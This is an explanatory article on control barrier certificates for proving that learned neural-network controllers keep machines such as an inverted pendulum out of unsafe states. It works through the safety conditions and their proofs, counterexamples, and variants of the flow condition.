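# Control barrier certificates for learned controllers: the safety conditions and the inverted pendulum test

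## What does it mean to prove that a learned controller is safe?

A control barrier certificate is a function on the states of a machine whose sign and rate of change prove that a controller never steers the machine from its permitted starting states into forbidden ones. These certificates are part of control theory, the study of rules that keep machines balanced, on course or at the right temperature, and they have drawn new interest since engineers began to use neural networks as controllers. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by trial and error or from examples. Because no person writes the control rule, no one can point to the line in it that keeps the machine safe. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) observed in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that a trained network may appear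 to work well in practice while its weights are too far removed from the controller's purpose to support strong claims about correctness.

The test example is the inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its lower end has to keep upright. Segways and drones pose a similar problem, but the pendulum is simpler. Two numbers, the rod's angle and its angular velocity, describe its state completely, so every step of a safety proof can be drawn in two dimensions.

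### The pendulum and its controller

The state of a machine is the list of numbers that, together with the control, settles what happens next. For the pendulum these are x1, the angle from upright in radians, and x2, the angular velocity in radians per second. Each state is a point in a plane, with angle along one axis and velocity along the other. The equations of motion are

x1' = x2

x2' = 9.8 sin(x1) + u

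where the prime marks a rate of change over time. The term 9.8 sin(x1) is the pull of gravity, which grows as the rod leans. The control input u is the angular acceleration that the motor adds. The number 9.8 fits a pendulum of 1 kilogram and 1 metre, the constants in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), where the motor can add at most 10 radians per second squared in either direction.

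Once u has a value, the right-hand sides give every state an arrow showing the direction and speed at which the state moves. The arrows together form a vector field, and the path that follows them from a given start is a trajectory. At the state x1 = x2 = π/15, for example, the rod leans by 12 degrees and the lean is growing by 12 degrees per second. With the motor off, the arrow there is about (0.21, 2.04), so the angular velocity is increasing at roughly 2 radians per second squared. After about 0.14 seconds, the rod is falling faster than 30 degrees per second, although it still leans by only 15 degrees.

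A feedback controller is a rule u = h(x1, x2) that sets the input from the current state. An engineer could write one by hand:

u = −9.8 sin(x1) − x1 − x2

The sine term cancels gravity, −x1 acts as a spring and −x2 as a brake. Substituting this rule for u in the equations of motion gives the closed-loop system,

x1' = x2

x2' = −x1 − x2

which has no free input left. At the state above, the arrow is now (0.21, −0.42), and the fall is slowing down. From each start there is exactly one trajectory, provided that the controller is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

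A learned controller replaces the formula with a network N, so the second equation becomes x2' = 9.8 sin(x1) + N(x1, x2). A computer can still evaluate the arrow at any state, but no terms cancel, and the expression for N may be pages long.

*Formal Synthesis of Safe Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) defines this pendulum's task with three nested boxes.

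| Set | States | Limits in degrees and degrees per second |
|---|---|---|
| Initial set X_I | x1 and x2 both within ±π/15 | ±12 |
| Safe box | x1 and x2 both within ±π/6 | ±30 |
| Domain X_D | x1 and x2 both within ±π/4 | ±45 |
| Unsafe set X_U | in the domain, outside the safe box | beyond ±30 in at least one variable |

The system may start anywhere in the initial set. The domain is the region the proof must cover, and the unsafe set forms a square frame around the safe box. The limits apply to velocity as well as angle, so an upright rod swinging at 35 degrees per second counts as unsafe.

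### What "safe" means, and why simulation does not show it

A controller is safe if no trajectory of the closed-loop system that starts in the initial set X_I ever enters the unsafe set. Zhang and colleagues require the state to be outside the unsafe set whenever it is in the domain. Taken literally, this puts no condition on a state that has left the domain. The gap does not matter for the pendulum, because the unsafe set is a frame around the safe box, and a continuous trajectory must cross that frame to leave the domain.

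A controller can be safe in this sense without settling the system at its target. For example, a rod that leans at 20 degrees forever, with the motor working to hold it there, is safe. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trained controllers usually stayed within the safety limits but could do poorly on stability, meaning how well the system settles at the target.

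Simulation alone cannot prove that a learned controller is safe. Suppose an engineer simulates the closed-loop system from a grid of 100 by 100 starting states covering the initial set. Neighbouring starts lie about a quarter of a degree apart, with infinitely many untested states between them. Each run stops after ten seconds or a thousand, whereas the safety claim covers all future time. The simulator also advances in small finite steps, so the paths it computes are approximate. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, concluded that verification by simulation is never exact and warned that simulation alone may miss bad behaviour.

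A controller's failures may well lie in a corner of the permitted starting states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition among programs that verify neural controllers. One test problem is a double pendulum with four state variables and a controller that violates its specification. Two of the programs, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, exposed the violation by starting all four variables at their highest permitted values. If failures occurred only in the top tenth of every range, random sampling would hit that region once in 10,000 tries on average.

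A single unsafe run can refute a claim of safety, but simulation introduces numerical error. When a simulated run breaks a safety requirement, the program CORA therefore recomputes it with rigorous error bounds before reporting a violation.

### Reachable sets

A program can follow trajectories from infinitely many starting states in one computation. The reachable set at time t is the set of all states that trajectories from the initial set can occupy at that time. Computing it exactly is intractable for nonlinear dynamics with a neural controller, so programs compute an over-approximation, a simple shape such as a box that contains every reachable state. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the procedure for motion in discrete steps. At each step, the program bounds where the whole current shape can go and encloses the result in a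 new shape. If none of the shapes touches the unsafe set, no trajectory does either.

The difficulty is that each shape contains some states that no trajectory reaches. The next step has to allow for those states too, so the excess compounds. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a controller for drug delivery, this compounding limits such tools to finite stretches of time. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) reports that performance degrades rapidly as the system grows more complex or the time horizon longer.

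The competition results support this. All twelve problems have a fixed time window, from 0.4 to 40 seconds. The window for the single pendulum, in a version with other constants, is one second. On the problem with the longest window, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, CORA's simulations looked stable but its reachable set grew out of control, and JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities. For a quadrotor with a five-second window, CORA completed the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, and JuliaReach completed a proof only for an initial set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables. So the method can produce proofs for neural controllers, sometimes quickly, but they cover only the next few seconds.

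Such a proof can be extended to all time if, at some moment, the enclosing shape lies wholly inside the initial set, because everything after that repeats what the computation has already covered. This requires every trajectory to be back inside the initial set at the same moment, and an over-approximation tight enough to show it. A controller can be safe without meeting this requirement, as with the pendulum that leans at 20 degrees forever.

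### A barrier in the way

The barrier approach involves finding a closed boundary between the initial set and the unsafe set, with the closed-loop vector field pointing inward everywhere on that boundary. It does not require locating the trajectories.

A barrier function B describes the boundary by assigning a number to each state, with values at or below 0 on the safe side. A level set of B is the set of states where B takes one particular value, like a contour line on a map. The boundary is the zero level set, where B = 0. The gradient of B lists its rates of change in each state variable and points in the direction in which B increases fastest. Safety depends on how B changes as the system moves. The rate of this change is the Lie derivative of B, which is calculated by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the vector field and adding the products.

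For the pendulum with the hand-written controller, one function that works is

B = x1² + x1x2 + x2² − 0.17

Its gradient is (2x1 + x2, x1 + 2x2), and the closed-loop vector field is (x2, −x1 − x2), so the Lie derivative is

(2x1 + x2) · x2 + (x1 + 2x2) · (−x1 − x2) = −(x1² + x1x2 + x2²)

On the zero level set, the expression in the last bracket equals 0.17, so the Lie derivative is −0.17 at every point of the set. B therefore decreases wherever a trajectory touches the boundary.

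The zero level set of this B is a tilted ellipse. It encloses the whole initial set, where B never exceeds about −0.04, and it reaches no further than 0.476 in either variable, short of the limit of π/6, or 0.524. A trajectory from the initial set to the unsafe set would have to take B from negative to positive. Because B changes continuously along the trajectory, it would have to rise through 0, but B is always falling when it equals 0. The pendulum under this controller is therefore safe for all time, and the proof took a few lines of algebra without simulating any trajectories. A barrier certificate is a B for which someone has proved the three facts used in this argument: B is at or below 0 on the initial set, above 0 on the unsafe set, and falling wherever it equals 0 in the domain.

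The certificate applies to B together with a particular controller, and it may not hold if the controller changes. With the motor off, the Lie derivative of the same B is about +1.8 at the point on the ellipse where x1 = x2 = 0.238, so the trajectory through that point crosses the boundary outward.

The ellipse also shows why a barrier can be easier to find than a reachable set. It contains many states that no trajectory from the initial set visits, but this does no harm because the overestimate does not grow over time. *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that a barrier need only roughly approximate the reachable set. A search for one can use the equations of motion without solving them, and can take the unsafe set into account from the start.

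### From polynomials to networks

The mathematics behind barrier certificates dates back to 1942, when Mitio Nagumo proved a theorem on the conditions under which solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set. Prajna introduced the term "barrier certificate" in *Barrier Certificates for Nonlinear Model Validation* (2003), which used such functions to prove that a proposed model could not have produced a given set of measurements, rather than to prove safety. Later papers, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, often trace the concept to the 2006 journal version.

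*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the use of barrier certificates to prove safety. Hybrid systems mix continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns a heater on. The method was modeled on the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every motion and so proves stability without solving the equations. In his thesis, Prajna also proved a converse, that under reasonable technical conditions a safe continuous system always has a barrier certificate, so the difficulty for such systems is finding it.

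Prajna and Jadbabaie searched for barrier certificates among polynomials, using an optimisation method that tries to write an expression as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The method suits machines whose equations are polynomial. The pendulum's equations contain a sine, which must first be removed by a change of variables or approximated, possibly with some loss of precision. A neural controller adds a term that is much harder to handle than the sine.

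For a pendulum with wider limits, Zhu and colleagues proved the safety of a simpler rule instead of the network itself. They extracted the rule, −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the velocity, from the trained network and proved it safe with a polynomial barrier. They noted that this proof does not carry over to the network. The network still ran the pendulum, and the rule acted as a shield, taking over whenever the network proposed an action that would move the pendulum out of the region proved safe. In their simulations of the pendulum, the shield never had to intervene.

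A proof about the network itself needs a more flexible family of barrier functions. In *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks*, Zhao and colleagues made B a neural network too, to their knowledge for the first time, and applied it to systems without a control input. Later in 2020 they trained a controller network and a barrier network together, then checked the pair with a solver. The result fits the opening definition of a control barrier certificate because the barrier is found together with one fixed controller.

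## What must hold on the initial set, the unsafe set and the domain?

The three facts that proved the ellipse safe become conditions for any closed-loop system whose initial set X_I and unsafe set X_U lie inside a domain X_D. B has to be differentiable on the domain, and:

1. B ≤ 0 at every state in X_I.
2. B > 0 at every state in X_U.
3. The Lie derivative of B is negative at every state in X_D where B = 0.

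Zhao and colleagues call such a B a strict barrier certificate because the third condition excludes a Lie derivative of zero. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three conditions for systems without a control input. Other papers relax or tighten the third condition.

The first two conditions fix only the sign of B on the initial and unsafe sets. Elsewhere B may have either sign, so the pendulum's zero level set can lie anywhere between the 12-degree box and the 30-degree box. The third condition applies only on the zero level set, so B may rise along a trajectory for a while at other states.

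### Why the conditions are enough

The proof is by contradiction and makes the crossing argument for the ellipse exact. Suppose that a trajectory x(t) starts in X_I, stays in the domain, and is in X_U at some later time T. Let b(t) = B(x(t)) be the value of B along this trajectory.

1. Condition 1 gives b(0) ≤ 0, and condition 2 gives b(T) > 0.
2. B is continuous and the state moves without jumps, so b is continuous too. Let s be the first crossing time, meaning that b is never positive before s but is positive at moments as close after s as one likes.
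3. At the crossing, b(s) = 0. If b(s) were positive, b would already have been positive slightly earlier, or at the start if s = 0. If b(s) were negative, b would stay negative for a short while after s.
4. Pick a moment just after s at which b is positive. Between s and that moment b has risen, so its average rate of change is positive. As the chosen moment moves closer to s, these averages approach b'(s), the rate of change at s itself, which therefore cannot be negative.
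5. By the chain rule, b'(s) is the Lie derivative of B at the state x(s). That state is in the domain and B is 0 there, so condition 3 makes b'(s) negative. This contradicts step 4, so no such trajectory exists.

Step 4 allows b'(s) to be exactly 0, so the third condition has to exclude zero. The proof holds for any T because it uses only the moment of crossing. It also applies to each trajectory separately, so it still holds when several trajectories leave the same state. This can happen when the vector field is only assumed to be continuous. Kranzlmüller and colleagues make only this assumption about the vector field, as do Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*.

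A similar argument, using moments just before s, shows that a trajectory with B below 0 never touches the zero level set while in the domain. If b reached 0 from below, its rate of change at that moment would have to be at least 0.

### What each condition rules out

A point moves along a line at constant speed, x' = 1. It starts between 0 and 1, the unsafe set runs from 3 to 4, and the domain runs from 0 to 10. The point enters the unsafe set after two to three seconds, so no barrier certificate exists. Each of the functions below still meets two of the three conditions.

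| B | On X_I | On X_U | Lie derivative where B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − x | 4 to 5, **fails** | 1 to 2, holds | −1 at x = 5, holds |
| −1 | −1, holds | −1, **fails** | B is never 0, holds |
| x − 2 | −2 to −1, holds | 1 to 2, holds | +1 at x = 2, **fails** |

In the first row, trajectories cross the zero level set only in the permitted direction, from positive to negative. But the crossing point x = 5 lies beyond the unsafe set, so the starting states and the unsafe states are on the same side of it. The constant in the second row doesn't separate the starting states from the unsafe states either. It passes the third condition because there is no state at which to test it, and a training procedure can cause the same problem by pushing the zero level set out of the domain. The function in the third row has its zero between the starting and unsafe states, but the point moves through it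 in the wrong direction.

B must also be differentiable. Suppose B is −1 for x below 2 and +1 from 2 onwards. All three conditions hold, again because B is never 0, but the point still reaches the unsafe set. Step 3 of the proof fails because a function with a jump can change sign without passing through 0.

The usual kinds of neural network are continuous but can have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. ReLU, the most common building block, has a kink at 0 because it outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the zero level set runs along a kink, B has no gradient there and the third condition cannot be evaluated. Zhao and colleagues therefore build the barrier from a smooth version of ReLU, 0.5x + √(0.25x² + 0.0001), but keep plain ReLU for the controller, which only has to be Lipschitz continuous. Peruffo and colleagues rule out plain ReLU in their barriers for the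 same reason.

### A pendulum certificate by hand

The formula for the ellipse that certified the hand-written controller need not come from a lucky guess. The closed-loop system is again x1' = x2 and x2' = −x1 − x2. Start from a general quadratic with unknown coefficients,

B = p x1² + q x1x2 + r x2² − c

The gradient is (2p x1 + q x2, q x1 + 2r x2). Multiplying by the vector field and collecting terms gives the Lie derivative

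−q x1² + (2p − q − 2r) x1x2 + (q − 2r) x2²

The simplest expression that is negative everywhere except at the upright resting state is −(x1² + x2²). To get it, set q = 1. The last bracket must then equal −1, which makes r = 1, and the middle bracket must vanish, which makes p = 1.5. The result is

B = 1.5 x1² + x1x2 + x2² − c

The flow condition now holds for every positive c, so the other two conditions decide what c can be.

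B must not exceed 0 on the initial box, so c must be at least the maximum of the quadratic part there. The quadratic part is bowl-shaped, so its maximum over the box is at a corner. It equals 3.5 · (π/15)², or about 0.1535, at (π/15, π/15) and only 0.0658 at (π/15, −π/15). The other two corners repeat these values. The worst permitted start is therefore a rod that leans by 12 degrees and is falling further at 12 degrees per second.

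On the unsafe frame, B must be positive, so c has to be smaller than the quadratic part ever gets there. The quadratic part grows along every straight line out of the origin, and so it comes closest to its minimum along the frame's inner edge, the border of the 30-degree box. There are two kinds of side to check:

- On the sides where the angle is ±π/6, the smallest value is 1.25 · (π/6)², about 0.3427.
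- On the sides where the velocity is ±π/6, the smallest value is 5/6 · (π/6)², about 0.2285. It occurs where the rod leans 10 degrees one way while rotating at 30 degrees per second the other way.

Any c from 0.1536 to 0.2284 therefore works, and c = 0.19 is near the middle. The resulting ellipse reaches 22.3 degrees in angle and 27.4 degrees per second in velocity. On the ellipse, x1² + x2² is at least 0.105, so B falls there at a rate of at least 0.105 per second.

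The only fact the proof uses about the initial set is that B ≤ 0 on it. Every state inside the ellipse is therefore a safe start, even if it lies outside the initial box. The ellipse has three times the area of the initial box and covers just under half of the safe box. Inside it, the magnitude of u is at most about 4.1 radians per second squared, well within a motor limit of 10.

If c were 0.25 instead of 0.19, the ellipse would reach 31.4 degrees per second, beyond the velocity limit. Some unsafe states would then have B below 0, so condition 2 would fail. If c were 0.15, the ellipse would miss two corners of the initial box, so condition 1 would fail. Setting c = 0.19 proves the same controller safe. A violated condition rules out the candidate B, but the controller may still be safe, so a failed search for a certificate is not evidence of a fault in the controller.

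The same ellipse can certify a learned controller, if the controller is close enough to the hand-written rule. Let the network's output differ from the rule by an error e, which may vary from state to state. The Lie derivative becomes

−(x1² + x2²) + (x1 + 2x2) · e

On the ellipse, the first term is at most −0.105 and |x1 + 2x2| is at most 0.872, so an error of up to 0.12 in either direction cannot make the sum positive. Any network that stays within 0.12 of the rule on the ellipse therefore has the same certificate, whatever it does elsewhere. This tolerance is tight, at about 3 percent of the largest input the rule uses there. If the error is larger, the ellipse may still work, but proving it requires checking the Lie derivative with the network's actual output. Training B together with the controller lets the boundary adapt to the network.

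The recipe depends on the pendulum settling at a resting state in the middle of the initial set, which is why the quadratic part of this B, a Lyapunov function, works as a barrier. Peruffo and colleagues stress that the search for barriers does not in general reduce to stability analysis, which needs the starting states to lie around a stable resting state. The moving point on the line, for example, has no resting state, but it is safe if it starts between 3 and 4 and the unsafe set runs from 0 to 1. B = 2 − x proves this because it is at most −1 on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and its Lie derivative is −1.

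### What the domain does

That point leaves the domain after six or seven seconds, when it passes x = 10. This is harmless on a line, because the point keeps moving away from the unsafe set, but in a plane a trajectory can leave the domain on one side and come back in on another.

The flow condition applies only inside X_D, and step 5 of the proof uses it at the state where the trajectory crosses the zero level set. If the crossing happens outside the domain, step 5 is not available. The following system shows the consequence:

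x1' = 1 − x2

x2' = x1

All trajectories circle the point (0, 1) anticlockwise, once every 2π (about 6.3) seconds. Let the domain be the rectangle with x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between 0 and 0.5. Let the initial set be the disc of radius 0.1 around (1, 0.2), the unsafe set the disc of the same radius around (−1, 0.2), and B = −x1.

All three conditions hold. B is at most −0.9 on the initial disc and at least 0.9 on the unsafe disc. The zero level set is the line x1 = 0, where the Lie derivative is −(1 − x2) = x2 − 1, which is at most −0.5 within the strip. Motion in the strip crosses the line from left to right, away from the unsafe disc.

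The trajectory that starts at (1, 0.2) moves up and to the right and leaves the strip through the top at 0.27 seconds. It then travels over the top of the circle and crosses the line x1 = 0 at a height of 2.28, where B is rising at a rate of 1.28. It re-enters the strip on the left at 4.22 seconds and reaches (−1, 0.2), the centre of the unsafe set, at 4.49 seconds.

Whether this contradicts the theorem depends on the definition of "safe", which differs between papers. In the original result, Prajna and Jadbabaie claim only that no trajectory "contained in" the domain goes from the initial set to the unsafe set. Peruffo and colleagues repeat that wording. In *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Rantzer (2005) state explicitly that the trajectory must stay in the domain up to the time T when it reaches the unsafe set. The circling trajectory does not contradict these statements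 because it spends almost four seconds outside the domain.

Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the stronger definition of safety given earlier for the pendulum, under which the state must be outside X_U whenever it is in X_D. At 4.49 seconds the circling state is in both sets. The three conditions therefore do not imply safety under this definition, so the theorem as these two papers state it is false in general. Zhao and colleagues give no proof, and Zhang and colleagues give a short argument in which they follow B along the trajectory as though the flow condition applied throughout.

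Two further versions avoid the problem by assuming that the state stays in the domain. Kranzlmüller and colleagues claim without qualification that no trajectory from the initial set ever reaches the unsafe set, but their vector field is defined only on the domain. The claim is correct if the machine cannot leave the domain. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), a paper on a tool that trains certificates and controllers, requires the state to lie at all times in the domain minus the unsafe set. Read literally, this means the machine must stay in the domain, which the three conditions alone cannot guarantee. For a physical machine, the edge of the domain is usually just a boundary that an engineer chose, and the motion continues past it.

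### Why the pendulum escapes the problem

The pendulum's unsafe frame reaches the edge of the domain, so condition 2 makes B positive on the whole edge. To leave the domain, a trajectory from the initial set would have to cross this edge. But it would have stayed in the domain until then, so the five steps apply and B would be at most 0 when it reached the edge. This is a contradiction, so the trajectory never leaves.

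Lipschitz continuity near each state guarantees that a trajectory exists for some time, but in principle the state could still go to infinity in finite time. Because the pendulum's state stays in a closed, bounded region, this cannot happen, so its trajectories continue for all time and the guarantee holds for all time.

In all five test problems in the paper by Zhao and colleagues, the unsafe set is everything in the domain outside a smaller box. The problems are a car following a line, a pendulum, an oscillator, a bicycle and an abstract system with three variables. The paper's general theorem is too strong as stated, but this does not affect the results for these problems.

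### Obstacles inside the domain

The shape changes when the danger is an object to avoid. The second test problem of Zhang and colleagues concerns aircraft collision avoidance. It has two position variables, x1 and x2, and an angle θ, with the equations

x1' = −0.1 sin(θ)

x2' = 0.1 cos(θ) − 0.1

θ' = −u

In the domain, the positions x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and θ lies between 0 and π. The aircraft may start anywhere within 0.5 of the origin, at any angle in that range. The unsafe set is a block near one corner, with x1 between 0.5 and 0.75 and x2 between 0.5 and 1. Most of the domain's boundary lies outside the unsafe set, so condition 2 does not constrain B there, and a trajectory may leave the domain there.

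Some trajectories leave the domain. At the starting state where all three variables are 0, the published barrier is about −0.88, well on the safe side. The published controller outputs about 0.97 there, so θ immediately falls below 0 and the state leaves the domain. The proof no longer applies from then on, even though the aircraft's position is still in the middle of the map.

In this problem, the equations keep the aircraft out of the unsafe block under any controller, with or without a certificate. Since cos(θ) is never greater than 1, x2 never increases. Every start has x2 at 0.5 or below, and the block begins at x2 = 0.5. The only starts with x2 exactly 0.5 have x1 = 0. For x2 to stay at 0.5, cos(θ) must stay at 1, which makes sin(θ) zero and keeps x1 at 0, outside the block. A successful run on this problem is therefore weak evidence that the method can handle obstacles.

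### Closing the gap

The most direct fix is to impose the flow condition on all states, as *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) does. No trajectory can leave the whole space, so the five steps always apply and the guarantee has no time limit. For the circling system, B = −x1 correctly fails this condition, because on the line x1 = 0 the Lie derivative is positive above x2 = 1. Extending the strip upwards to x2 = 2.5 would reveal the same fault, because the domain would then contain the whole path from the initial disc to the unsafe one. The drawback is having to prove an inequality about a neural network over an unbounded region, or at least a much larger one.

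A second repair keeps the domain and adds the condition that B must be positive on the domain's entire edge. The argument for the pendulum then applies unchanged, with or without an obstacle inside. The extra condition has the same form as condition 2, so a program that can check one can check the other. However, the controller must now keep the machine in the domain forever. That suits a pendulum or a hovering drone, but an aircraft that is supposed to fly on past the obstacle can never satisfy the condition.

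If a system is meant to leave the domain, it is enough that it cannot return. Prajna and Rantzer guarantee this by requiring one of two conditions for each separate piece of the region outside the domain: either no trajectory that enters the piece ever leaves it, or no trajectory enters it from outside. A trajectory that exits the domain must then enter a piece of the first kind and stay there. The circling system fails this test because the region around the strip is a single piece that trajectories both enter and leave. In the aircraft problem, a trajectory that exits through the bottom edge, x2 = −1, cannot return because x2 never increases, but one that exits through θ = 0 can, because the controller can turn the angle back.

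## How do the versions of the flow condition differ, and what is a control barrier function?

The flow condition used so far is the strict one. Papers on barrier certificates also use three other versions. All four keep the sign conditions on the initial and unsafe sets, but they differ in what they require of the Lie derivative and at which states.

| Version | Requirement on the Lie derivative | States where it applies |
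|---|---|---|
| Strict | below 0 | B = 0 |
| Non-strict | at most 0 | B = 0 |
| Convex | at most 0 | whole domain |
| Exponential | at most λB, for a constant λ fixed in advance | whole domain |

The strict version needs the fewest assumptions about the machine, but it excludes every B whose zero level set contains a resting state or a state where the motion runs along the level set instead of through it. Some of the boundaries it excludes are safe.

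### Why a Lie derivative of zero needs care

The non-strict version of the condition, which allows a Lie derivative of 0 on the boundary, is unsound by itself. Prajna gives a one-dimensional counterexample in which a point moves with x' = 1, starts at −1 or below, and must never reach 1 or above. The function B = x³ has the right sign on both the initial and unsafe sets and equals 0 only at x = 0. Its gradient there is 3x² = 0, so the Lie derivative is also 0 and the non-strict condition holds, yet the point passes through 0 and reaches the unsafe set. The function B = x has the same zero level set but correctly fails the condition, because its Lie derivative is 1.

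*The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination* (2011) reports that a version of the flow condition proposed in 2004, which checked the Lie derivative only where B = 0, was unsound until it was modified in 2007.

Prajna repairs the non-strict version by also requiring that the gradient of B not vanish anywhere on the zero level set and that the vector field be Lipschitz continuous near each state of an open domain. The repair relies on Nagumo's theorem, which applies to a continuous vector field and a closed set of states K. By this theorem, every state of K has at least one trajectory that starts there and stays in K for a while if and only if the vector field is tangent to K at every state of K. A direction is tangent to K at a state of K if a short step from that state in that direction ends at a distance from K that is negligible compared with the length of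 the step.

Let K be the set where B ≤ 0. Where the gradient of B is nonzero on the boundary of K, the tangent directions are exactly those along which B does not increase to first order, so Nagumo's condition becomes the non-strict flow condition. Where the gradient is zero, every direction passes the non-strict condition, including the one that leads straight out of K, as happens with B = x³.

The Lipschitz requirement is needed because Nagumo's theorem guarantees only that at least one trajectory from each start stays in the set. Prajna's second example is x' = x^(1/3) with B = x, a start at exactly 0 and an unsafe set from 1 upwards. The gradient of B is 1 and its Lie derivative at 0 is 0. One trajectory stays at 0 forever, but another, x = (2t/3)^(3/2), also starts at 0 and reaches the unsafe set after 1.5 seconds. A Lipschitz vector field has only one trajectory from each start, so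 that trajectory must stay in the set.

Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated Nagumo's 1942 paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The 1942 paper already contains the strict version of the flow condition as a separate theorem, for functions that may change over time and need not be differentiable.

The pendulum shows what the repair gains. Under the hand-written controller u = −9.8 sin(x1) − x1 − x2, consider the disc

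B = x1² + x2² − 0.2

The Lie derivative is 2x1x2 + 2x2(−x1 − x2) = −2x2². On the circle this is negative except at (0.447, 0) and (−0.447, 0), where the rod is momentarily still at 25.6 degrees. The strict condition fails at those two points, but the repaired version applies because the gradient has length 0.89 all round the circle and the vector field is Lipschitz. The disc is therefore invariant, meaning that no trajectory leaves it. At (0.447, 0), for example, the vector field is (0, −0.447), which is tangent to the circle. The rod then starts to swing back, and B is roughly −0.13t³ after t seconds, for small t. The disc contains the whole initial box and fits inside the 30-degree box, so the controller is safe.

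### Conditions over the whole domain

Under the convex version, B never rises along any trajectory in the domain. Since B is at most 0 at the start, it stays at most 0, so the state cannot enter the unsafe set. This proof is shorter than the crossing argument and needs neither a nonzero gradient nor a Lipschitz vector field. The disc meets the convex condition because −2x2² is never positive, but x³ does not because 3x² is positive everywhere except at 0.

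The convex version gets its name because any weighted average of two functions that meet it also meets it. The strict version lacks this property because it applies only at states where a function equals 0, and the average may equal 0 at states where neither function does. For polynomials, convexity lets an optimiser search for the unknown coefficients directly using the sum-of-squares method. Prajna reports that if the degrees are fixed, the computation needed grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

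The drawback of the convex version is that it excludes any B that rises along a trajectory anywhere, even far from the boundary. For example, suppose x' = 1 − x, so that x settles at 1. The starting states lie between −1 and 0.5, and the unsafe set is everything from 2 upwards. The function B = x − 1.5 meets the strict version because its Lie derivative is −0.5 at x = 1.5, where B = 0. It fails the convex version because it rises along every trajectory that starts below 1.

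Over the whole line, a convex-version certificate would have to fall until x = 1 and rise after it, and still be lower at −1 than at 2. A parabola with its lowest point at 1 is higher at −1 than at 2, and a cubic has either zero or two turning points, so the simplest polynomial that works has degree 4. Under the strict version, a straight line solves the same problem.

Kong, He and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems*, proposed the exponential version to get round this. Along a trajectory, the product e^(−λt)B changes at the rate e^(−λt) times (Lie derivative − λB), which is at most 0, so the product never rises. B at time t is therefore at most e^(λt) times its starting value, and since that value is at most 0, B stays at or below 0. With λ = −1 the straight line satisfies the condition, because 1 − x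 ≤ 1.5 − x at every x. For a fixed λ the certificates again form a convex set, so the same optimiser can search for them. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) uses this version as its working definition of a barrier certificate.

Kong and colleagues describe a negative λ as less conservative than the convex version. That is true on the safe side, where λB is positive and B may rise. Where B is positive, λB is negative, so B must fall at some minimum rate, which the convex version does not require. The disc fails the exponential condition for every negative λ because at (0.5, 0), outside the circle, B is 0.05 and the Lie derivative is 0. It fails for every positive λ at the upright resting state, where the Lie derivative is 0 and B is −0.2. The disc therefore passes only with λ = 0, which is the convex version. A negative λ forces B ≤ 0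 at every resting state in the domain, so a machine with a resting state in its unsafe set has no certificate of this kind.

A search for a strict certificate can use the same algebra. It can fix any function m of the state and require the Lie derivative minus m·B to be negative throughout the domain. Where B = 0, the extra term vanishes, leaving the strict condition. If m is also unknown, the product m·B makes the problem non-convex, so Prajna alternated between solving for B with m fixed and solving for m with B fixed. Prajna tested the method on a three-variable system with a controller that switches on and off and a disturbance of limited size.

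1. With m set to 0, the search for B gave a proof for disturbances up to 0.005.
2. With that B fixed, the search for m raised the limit to 0.625.
3. With that m fixed, a search for a new B raised it to 1, which was the target.

Convexity helps an optimiser when B depends linearly on its unknown coefficients, as a polynomial does. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so training a neural B is a non-convex problem under any of the four versions. The convex version then has little advantage to make up for the barrier functions it excludes.

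### Discrete time

Many models describe a machine in discrete steps, where x⁺ = f(x) is the state that follows x. These models have no Lie derivative, and checking only the states where B = 0 is not enough, because a trajectory can jump from B = −0.5 to B = 0.5 in one step. The usual condition is that B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state where B(x) ≤ 0. If B starts at or below 0, it then stays at or below 0.

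Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, train networks to meet a looser condition that allows B to rise for a few steps. It has a number of steps k and a tolerance ε > 0:

1. B ≤ 0 on the initial set.
2. B > (k − 1)ε on the unsafe set.
3. One step raises B by at most ε, from any state where B ≤ (k − 1)ε.
4. After k steps B is no higher than before, from any state where B ≤ 0.

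The fourth condition keeps B at or below 0 at steps k, 2k, 3k and so on. Between those steps B can rise at most k − 1 times, by at most ε each time, so it never exceeds (k − 1)ε and the state never enters the unsafe set. When k = 1, these are the ordinary conditions.

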